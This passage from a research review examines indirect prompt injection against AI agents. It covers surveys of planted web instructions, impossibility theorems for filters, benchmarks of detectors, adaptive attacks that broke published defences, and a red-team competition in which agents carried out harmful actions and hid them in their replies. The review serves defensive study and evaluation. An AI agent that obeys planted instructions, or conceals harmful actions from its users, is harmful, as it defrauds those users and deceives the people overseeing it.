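The comparison with human employees is also imperfect. Companies accept that staff sometimes fall for fraud, and they manage the losses by capping refunds and requiring second signatures. But a swindler usually has to deceive each employee separately, while a text that misleads one copy of a model may mislead many others. Limits on each agent therefore need to account for how many agents could fail at once.

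### What observers have found in the field

Attackers have certainly planted text for agents to read. Evidence that agents obeyed it and caused real losses is much thinner.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful count of injections on public web pages. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then checked the matches, partly by hand. Fewer than half of the matches were real injections, and the rest came from pages such as tutorials and news articles about the subject. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

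The site's own operator had placed 80.6% of these injections, so most were not attacks in the usual sense. The researchers then added examples from two other search services, for a total of about 15,400. Of these, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve how a model would describe someone or something. The researchers also found year-old copies of some of the pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

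Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the planted texts on 13 models. They presented each page in four formats and asked the models to summarize it. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial closed models. In six runs the model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so these rates do not measure how often a complete agent would take a harmful action.

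The count is a lower bound because it misses unfamiliar wording, most languages other than English, text in images, pages behind a login, and sites that show planted text only to AI visitors. It also provides little evidence about private inboxes, where attackers would reach the bill-paying agent.

Google searched the same archive, which adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for prompt injections and published its findings in April 2026. It used known phrases to find candidates, a model to classify them and people to check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data, and others tried to make an agent delete its user's files, but Google considered them crude.

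The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not estimate how common these texts are, so the increase could represent a few pages or thousands. Its researchers counted planted text and did not observe agents obeying it.

Security companies have found individual cases with more serious aims. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes about a dozen. Several were meant to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to an attacker's account. In another, a fraudulent advertisement contained text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Of all the attempts the group detected, 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output, and 14.2% were meant to destroy data.

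Unit 42 writes that criminals are using indirect prompt injection as a weapon, but that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad-checking agent. Both statements can be true, because the first requires only that criminals have attempted attacks.

In April 2026 Forcepoint, another security company, published ten indirect prompt injection payloads found on live websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* explains in general terms how an agent would carry out the planted instructions. The payloads' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Sewani told the magazine that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk and that the impact grows with an agent's privileges,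 which is the main argument for restricting agents.

Forcepoint showed a system following planted instructions in a laboratory. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested a single email summariser with no protection and set the criteria for success beforehand. The August 2026 result confirms that the attack can work on an undefended system, but it does not show whether the attack works on defended products or has had real victims.

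Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings to make agents more likely to find them. That suggests more planning than went into most of the texts in Google's survey, but the number of campaigns doesn't measure how many agents paid.

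Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection, so they have a commercial reason to present attempts as a serious threat. Unit 42, Palo Alto's research team, lists four of the company's products before describing any cases. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, need customers to believe that their agents are safe enough to use. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it gives no numbers.

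A lack of confirmed losses is also less reassuring than it seems, because a fraudulent payment by an agent can look like any other payment in the records, and a company that discovers one has little reason to announce it. With invoices as large as those in the campaign Sublime Security observed, attackers could profit even if very few attempts succeeded.

Google offers a plausible explanation for why attacks have been crude so far. Attackers weigh effort against likely gains, and until recently even a misled agent often couldn't carry out a harmful task reliably. Agents are now more capable, and AI makes the attack text easier to write, so Google expects attacks to grow in number and quality.

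## Whether a reliable detector is possible

A detector that caught nearly every injection and almost never flagged a harmless email would make some rules, approval prompts and restrictions unnecessary. Several research groups have tried to prove that no such detector can exist, but their proofs cover less than the papers' titles suggest. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from running detectors on the kind of text that agents read.

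### A theorem about fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that screen prompts before a model receives them. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are sealed messages that anyone can make quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation, and cryptographers commonly make this assumption. Take any source G of harmless prompts that can produce many different ones. Then there is a model M′ and a source G′ of adversarial prompts with two properties:

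- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output;
- no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

Such a filter could block the harmful prompts only by blocking the harmless ones about as often.

A company has roughly this arrangement when it uses a small classifier to screen a large agent's email. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, far smaller than models like GPT-5. Companies keep filters small because large ones add delay and cost.

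The theorem does not cover filters as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues exclude them because anyone with a trustworthy filter that strong could use it in place of the model, and because someone would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The first reason fits their problem, in which nobody trusts the model. It is weaker for injection, where the operator trusts the agent's model well enough but distrusts the email, so a second copy of the model, with no tools and a single question to answer, could still be useful. The second reason also applies to injection, because an attacker can try to mislead that copy too.

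Another limit of the theorem is that it proves only that some model is impossible to filter, not that any model in actual use is. Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. One such model is enough for their purpose, because an outside body that imposes a filter on every company's model needs it to work on all of them, but a business with one agent needs a filter for only that agent's model. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have led to real thefts, such as the loss of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often a particular detector will fail.

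The theorem concerns only filters without access to the model's internal values, so it does not cover activation probes, which read those values. A second theorem extends the result to filters on a model's output, including filters with more computing power than the model, when judging whether an output is harmful is itself very hard. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A program can easily recognise a payment to an account missing from an approved list, so the second theorem does not rule out that kind of check.

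### The overlap between trusted and untrusted text

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, by Pant, Lohani and Kumar, looks for a limit inside the model. Suppose someone picks one of the model's internal representations, with equal chances that it came from trusted or untrusted text, and a classifier has to guess which. The smallest possible error rate is

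P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that trusted and untrusted text give to the same range of representations. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

If TV is 0.9, the best classifier has an error of ½ × 0.1, or 5%, and more training or computing power would not lower it. This classifier picks whichever source makes the representation more likely, so it can err only on representations that both sources produce. The two distributions share a tenth of their probability, and the classifier gets half of that wrong.

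The formula is standard, and the important question is whether the distributions overlap, and by how much. Pant and colleagues prove that they overlap for the embeddings that enter the model, because the same word gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. They also found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts appeared in ordinary user messages.

But a word's embedding changes as it passes through the model's layers and picks up information from its context. A detector would use these later, contextual states, and for them Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. Their supporting evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, in which they compared the states produced by 300 texts of each kind. The two groups were furthest apart in an early layer and moved somewhat closer together towards the end. However, their distance measure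 does not determine TV, so two groups of states can be close by that measure without sharing a single state.

A small overlap would also matter little in practice. If the total variation distance were 0.9999, no classifier could separate the two distributions perfectly, but the best one would err only once in 20,000 cases.

The formula also describes a slightly different task from a detector's. The agent software already knows which text came from a tool, so it doesn't need a classifier for that. A detector has to find the few injected texts among many harmless ones, all of them untrusted. The same formula applies if TV measures the distance between injected and harmless texts, but Pant and colleagues did not measure that distance.

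They also argue more broadly that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention, because training covers finitely many wordings and an attacker has unlimited others. This supports the claim that training alone can't certify a model as safe. In the last step of the proof, they also treat the lack of a guarantee as an actual failure, although a model could in principle behave correctly on wordings that nobody checked.

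Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which something outside the model authorises tool calls, so their theorem does not apply to external rule checks. They recommend separating authorisation from the model in this way.

### When a genuine message and an attack look the same

A simpler argument applies to every detector, however powerful. Suppose a supplier has changed banks and emails a bill with a new account number. In another case, a fraudster sends exactly the same email. If the agent has no way to check the change, it has the same information both times and must pay with the same probability p. The chance of a wrong decision is p in the case of fraud and 1 − p in the genuine case, so

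p + (1 − p) = 1

and the agent cannot make both errors unlikely. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* proves this in general form. The same holds for a human clerk or a rule check. A list of approved accounts simply settles for one of the errors and blocks both payments.

The proof assumes that two such cases exist. The paper acknowledges that they may not exist in every deployment, and that a trustworthy way to verify the claim removes the problem. A phone call to the supplier would be enough to verify it.

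Many injections are easier to detect than this. A genuine bill almost never contains an instruction for the reader's software to forward an inbox, so a detector can look for such instructions. The argument rules out a detector that settles every case from the text alone, but it doesn't establish how well one could do against planted instructions.

Nobody has proved that a reliable detector is possible, either. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that formal guarantees against the worst possible input exist only for small models in toy settings.

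### Very good scores on one benchmark

The theorem about fast filters does not rule out using a large model as a detector, and some of the best published scores come from this approach. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) uses general-purpose models to find injected text in each tool output and remove it before the agent reads the rest. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o missed 0.23% of injected outputs and flagged 0.07% of harmless ones. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% and flagged 0.56%, and no attacks succeeded after it had filtered the outputs. The same attacks succeeded 55% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4.1, so a model that often follows injected instructions can still be good at detecting them.

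Weaker detectors did much worse. GPT-3.5 missed 15.7% of the injected outputs. A small classifier missed 22.0% and flagged 28.4% of the harmless outputs, and the share of tasks completed under attack dropped from 64% to 30%.

A detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate cannot exceed the TV between injected and harmless texts. GPT-4o's result therefore puts TV at about 0.997 or higher for these texts and the least possible error at 0.15% or lower, so an almost perfect detector exists for this set of attacks.

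The set covered only four fixed forms of attack on one benchmark, though, and scores of this kind often fall on unfamiliar data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 collections of harmless and malicious prompts. In the usual test, which holds back some examples from every collection, the probe for one model scored 0.996, where chance is 0.5. When Fomin held back a whole collection at a time, the score fell to 0.912. Scores for three other models fell by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

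This is probably because the collections are easy to tell apart. Another classifier identified which collection a text came from 96.6% of the time. Several collections were entirely malicious and several entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising the collection while learning little about attacks. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's own inputs

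*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) is the most informative comparison so far. It covers fifteen downloadable detectors, including two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and several models released in 2026 for use with agents. All but one of the fifteen have fewer than 600 million parameters. Liu also tested two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges that were given the user's request along with each tool output.

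The harmless texts had to resemble what an agent reads, and there could be no doubt that they were harmless. AgentDojo lists the correct tool calls for each user task. Liu ran those calls without an attack or a language model and saved what the tools returned, which gave 339 harmless outputs from the 97 tasks.

Liu made injected outputs by placing attacks wherever AgentDojo allows them and repeating the same calls. Any output that differed from its clean version counted as injected. An early attempt searched for the attack text instead, but it wrongly labelled many injected outputs as harmless because AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats an output. The main AgentDojo comparison used 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

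A second set came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer-service agents that must follow a company's rules. Its 675 retail and airline tasks produced 1,533 harmless outputs. The benchmark contains no attacks, so Liu took some from another collection, InjecAgent, and inserted them into product names, which an outside seller might write. This produced 584 injected outputs.

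The third set was BIPIA, from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). Liu used its emails, tables and code answers, with and without planted instructions. BIPIA has no agent or tool calls, but people often use it to compare detectors.

For each set, Liu adjusted every detector's threshold until it flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then counted how many injected texts it caught. The table gives the results for seven of the detectors and both judges.

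| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
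| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every injection on AgentDojo at this threshold. Across the fifteen detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the rankings on the two agent benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 0.28, which could easily be chance with fifteen detectors.

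False-alarm rates were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks. At default thresholds, the detectors' rankings by false-alarm rate had a correlation of 0.67. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% and 66.9%, and its false alarms on AgentDojo would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so testing it on ordinary prose would not have revealed this problem. PIGuard gave its highest score to a short message confirming a password update.

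### What the detectors had learned

Liu traced these differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The 95.1% in the table covers only BIPIA attacks that were not in that set. When Liu added attacks from the half of BIPIA that the training inputs came from, the figure rose only to 97.9%, so memorised attacks explain little of PIGuard's score. But its training data included the same kinds of emails and tables as the test, with instructions inserted in the same way.

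PIGuard's training set also includes 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks as short prompts. On τ-bench, where the same attacks appear inside long tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was different.

By contrast, Liu found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks in the five Horizon-Labs training sources most likely to contain it. Those sources do contain documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and the detector ranked first on both agent benchmarks. This suggests that developers can improve detectors considerably by training them on realistic inputs.

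The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only two detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) notes that most detectors are released as downloadable models without a paper, and Liu could find enough information to audit only these two. Liu also checked only for exact copies, so the audits would have missed paraphrases.

Formatting alone had a large effect on false alarm rates. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and its false alarm rate on τ-bench outputs fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled them as tool results instead of "other". Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. But neither change made a poor detector into a good one. With the field names removed and the false alarm rate held to 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections.

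### The attack goals that most detectors missed

A detector can also fail when the attacker's goal is unusual. All of AgentDojo's attacks aim to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA's attacks have a wider range of goals. Some tell the model to do an unrelated, harmless task, and others change how it answers the user's question, for example by reversing the text.

The unrelated tasks were the hardest to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them, but the next best detector caught 39%, and no other method in the comparison caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that changed the answer, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 61% of that code group and 1% of the attacks that changed the answer.

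Missing a request for harmless work does the user little harm, but it suggests that these detectors recognise particular kinds of attack and can't generally tell whether a text contains instructions that don't belong there. Attacks on a model's answers can also do real damage, as with the résumé that tells a model to award the top mark.

The judges may have done poorly partly because of how the prompt was worded. Liu tried only one wording, which asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested and told the judges to ignore ordinary requests between people. Fomin tested four prompts with one judge model, and its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. *PromptArmor*'s much better scores came from larger models and a more careful prompt, but they cover only AgentDojo's action attacks. Nobody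 has published a comparison of those larger models with Horizon-Labs on all three of Liu's sets.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means in use

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read one million tool outputs, of which 100 contain an injection. A detector with Horizon-Labs's AgentDojo results would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
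|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 82 of the 10,081 alarms, or about 0.8%, would be real. In general, if b is the share of outputs that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The figure of 100 in a million is only an illustration, since nobody knows the rate in private inboxes, and the results depend heavily on that rate. If 1% of the outputs contained injections, about 45% of the alarms would be real, but 1,780 attacks would get through.

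Whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one triggers. If each one stops a task, users will probably turn the detector off. If each one triggers a second check that takes a second of computing, the second checks for all million outputs take less than three hours in total. But the second check examines only flagged outputs, so it cannot catch the 18 attacks the detector missed. If the detector's errors are independent, an attacker who sends ten different texts has about an 86% chance of getting at least one past it.

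At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a sample of that size can't show that the true false-alarm rate is zero. A detector that flags about 0.9% of harmless outputs would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 339, so the result is compatible with almost 9,000 false alarms per million harmless outputs. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies, because the outputs come from only 97 tasks and many resemble one another. The 82.2% detection rate was measured at a looser threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, so an operator can't assume the same detection rate at the default threshold.

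*PromptArmor* reports a 0.07% false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, which would produce about 700 false alarms in the same million outputs. GPT-4o would also catch nearly all of the 100 injections, so roughly one alarm in eight would be real. That ratio is good enough for human review, if the rates hold outside AgentDojo and the operator can afford a large-model call for every tool output.

*From Detection to Decision* (2026) tests a system that allows texts with low detector scores, blocks those with high scores and defers the rest to a further check. This works only if the detector gives intermediate scores to the texts it gets wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 with a threshold chosen on ordinary benchmark data. All three passed, with high confidence, indirect injections meant to take over the model's behaviour, so those texts would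 never have reached the further check.

Calibration error measures the gap between a detector's stated confidence and how often it is right. For one of the detectors, the standard summary figure, averaged over all the texts, was 0.06, which looks good, but the error on the attacks alone was 0.91. When most of the texts are harmless, the average can be low even if the detector is wrong about nearly every attack.

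### What would settle the question

A detector that never fails is impossible wherever a genuine message and an attack look identical and nobody can check the difference. A broader claim of impossibility would require evidence that deployed models have the weakness Ball and colleagues constructed, or measurements showing that injected and harmless tool outputs overlap substantially. Good test results can count against a large overlap because each one sets a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of output, but so far only for the attacks in the benchmarks.

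Whether a detector can be good enough to rely on is an empirical question, and existing tests are too small to settle it. Suppose an operator wants at least half of the alarms to be real when 100 outputs in a million contain injections. A detector that catches 82 of them may then raise no more than 82 false alarms, or about one in 12,000 harmless outputs. To show a rate this low with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the detector on about 36,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm. These outputs should come from agents doing real work, since web pages and long documents are messier than the records in a simulation. People would have to check whatever the detector flagged, because real outputs might contain injections.

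The injected outputs should cover every kind of goal and use sources that no developer has trained on. Testers should fix the thresholds in advance. Liu chose them using the same harmless texts used for scoring, which makes the detectors look better than they are. The test should also include large models and the commercial detectors that Liu could not examine. If one detector caught nearly all the attacks in several unfamiliar settings at that false-alarm rate, the case for relying on detection would be much stronger, at least until attackers adapted to it. If the rankings changed with every new setting, as they did in Liu's tests, operators could not use published scores to choose a detector.

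Because false-alarm rates were fairly consistent across the two agent benchmarks, a company could answer part of this question itself by running a detector on a few weeks of its own agents' tool outputs and counting how many tasks the detector would have stopped.

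## Whether test results hold against attackers who adapt

Most reported scores for defences come from static attacks, but real attackers can adapt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that many earlier defences for image classifiers did well against static attacks but failed once someone adapted the attacks to them. A later study broke thirteen more defences, even though their designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

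### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues applied this kind of test to language models in an October 2025 paper, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The fourteen researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences, two mainly against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

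| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96%, compared with 2% for static attacks |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

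Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. The attack on MELON mostly worked even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, which suggests that defenders cannot rely on secrecy.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work, allowed a lot of computing, and let the attacker see a detector's confidence score after each try. They tested whether a defence could be broken, but did not study the resources needed to break it. They think a defence does not offer real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. An operator who mainly worries about mass-mailed fraud may reasonably care about the resources an attack needs, and the researchers accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

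More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online contest. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against people.

A success rate of 96% means that the attacker, who could revise the text many times for each case, eventually found one that worked in 96% of cases. It does not mean that 96 of every 100 planted emails work. Readers also cannot use the rates to rank the defences, because the researchers tested most of them on the benchmarks that each defence's designers had used.

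### A public competition

An open competition to attack current models gives a better idea of how often a single attempt works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

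Each scenario had a user's task, a place where a stranger could plausibly write, and a harmful action for the attacker to cause. In one, the attacker had to get an email-sorting assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. Participants wrote only the planted text. They did not know which model they were attacking, which matters because Anthropic had proposed the competition and its models performed best.

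An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of the attack. Program code checked the action in most scenarios, and a second model scored the reply for concealment. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment condition because many users read only the final reply, not the log of tool calls.

The success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counts as successful only if the agent's reply also meets the conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the conditions in about 53% of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply met them in only about 24% of such cases, so its rate of harmful action was roughly four times its 0.5% attack success rate. A user whose agent reports paying the wrong account can call the bank, but the money may already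 be gone.

Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they wanted. A stranger emailing an attack to someone's inbox knows neither the conversation nor the exact tool call to aim for. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally run alongside their models, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

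That description fits the attacker's knowledge, but it does not set an upper limit on harm. Besides requiring concealment, the rules gave the agent only one turn, so participants could not build up an attack over several exchanges. The success rate is also an average over all participants, including inexperienced ones, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes.

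Throughout the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, with no plateau to suggest that participants were running out of ideas. For some models it rose faster at times, perhaps because someone had found an approach that others could reuse.

The results look worse when counted by scenario than by attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of them (35%). Nasr and colleagues measured something closer to the rate by scenario, which explains much of the apparent gap between a rate of 0.5% in one study and rates above 90% in the other.

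### Newer models

The competition tested models from 2025. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, give some later figures, but their tests differ so much that readers need to know the number of attempts and the setting to interpret each rate.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached the 78.6% already mentioned. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk to an agent that clicks through websites.

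Attack success rates fell over the following months, reaching 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts (Anthropic, *System Card*, July 2026). The Decoder reports 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 on the same test.

This is substantial progress, and it weakens any argument based only on the 2025 rates. But although no attack succeeded in the card's 129 browser scenarios, at 95% confidence attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result also comes from one set of attackers working before the model was released, while people outside the company can keep trying for as long as the model is in use.

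All these figures are for Anthropic's models and cannot be applied to agents built on OpenAI's or Google's. The models tested are also no longer Anthropic's newest, since it announced a later pair in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What repeated attempts do

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

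1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A stranger can send 200 emails for almost nothing. Watching for failed attempts reduces this risk, because an operator who notices and blocks the attacker after 20 attempts cuts the chance to about 10%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's predictions can be too high or too low. The predictions below can be compared with the observed results for Opus 4.6 and those Narisetty and colleagues cite for Opus 4.5. Each prediction assumes that every later attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

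| Model and setting | Attempts | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but greatly overestimates attackers' success at a hundred or more, probably because cases differ in difficulty. In some, the attack succeeds on the first or second attempt, which raises the average, while others resist almost indefinitely. About a fifth of the Opus 4.6 cases withstood all 200 attempts.

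The competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, attacks should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 35%. Part of the difference is probably because participants did not divide their attempts evenly among the scenarios.

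This is good news for someone whose agent does one well-protected job. It helps less across many agents, because an attacker who fails against one can try others without knowing beforehand which are weak.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the danger, because attackers learn which texts work. Once a text has worked, its chance of working again is higher than 0.5%. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. The 44 sampled attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

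An attacker can practise on a private copy of an agent and send out only the text that worked. If 10,000 agents doing the same task each received a new attempt with a 0.5% chance of success, about 50 would be compromised. If they all received one text that works half the time, about 5,000 would be. The second number is too high for real inboxes, where tasks and surrounding messages vary, but the number of victims still can't be predicted from the success rate per attempt alone.

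### Whether rule checks do better

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was a rule check. In theory, rule checks should last longer, because rewording an email cannot change the decision on a given tool call. The attacker has to find a harmful call that the policy allows, or influence whatever sets the policy.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against one adaptive attack that they wrote. Progent limits an agent to the tool calls that a list of rules allows, and it uses a model to write the list. The attack targeted that model because it is the part of Progent that text can influence. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times.

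| Setting | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but the last column is weak evidence that it resists adaptation. An adaptive attack that does worse than the static one is probably a poor attack. The researchers suspect that the changes meant to influence the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. The counts are also small. Banking has only 72 cases (eight tasks times nine attacker goals), so the rise from 1.9% to 3.7% is about one more successful attack per run.

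The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, because the small model never acted on the planted text there, even without a defence. In Slack, Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 47.5% to 20.8%, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was doing less. Banking provides the clearest evidence of the three, because the agent completed as many tasks as before while successful static attacks fell by nine tenths.

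Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested one defence, one weak model and one hand-written attack template. They did not test an attack optimised with access to the model's internal values, or one confined to tools the agent was already allowed to use. They work for a company that builds such security tools, but they conclude that their result is consistent with rule checks being harder to beat and does not establish it.

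*guardscope* (2026) wrongly calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. Progent's developers had already attacked their own policy model and reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% with GPT-4o. *AutoDojo* is a much broader test, with ten defences and five main target models, but its attacker is limited. It does not know which defence it faces, learns only whether an attempt succeeded, and gets six rounds of revision to produce a text that has to work across several different user requests.

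Even this attacker was enough to expose some defences. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, Ma and colleagues found these changes:

| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Model that cleans tool outputs | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tool calls, with a model judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

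The adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time, no real improvement on the static attack. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, though it usually also reduced the agent's usefulness the most. DRIFT restricts what the agent can do, but it relies on a model to judge at runtime whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against it on all three models for which the researchers give figures. They found that adapting generally helped more against defences with a learned component like this. That supports the worry about judge models, although DRIFT's 6.4% is still far below the rates for the detectors.

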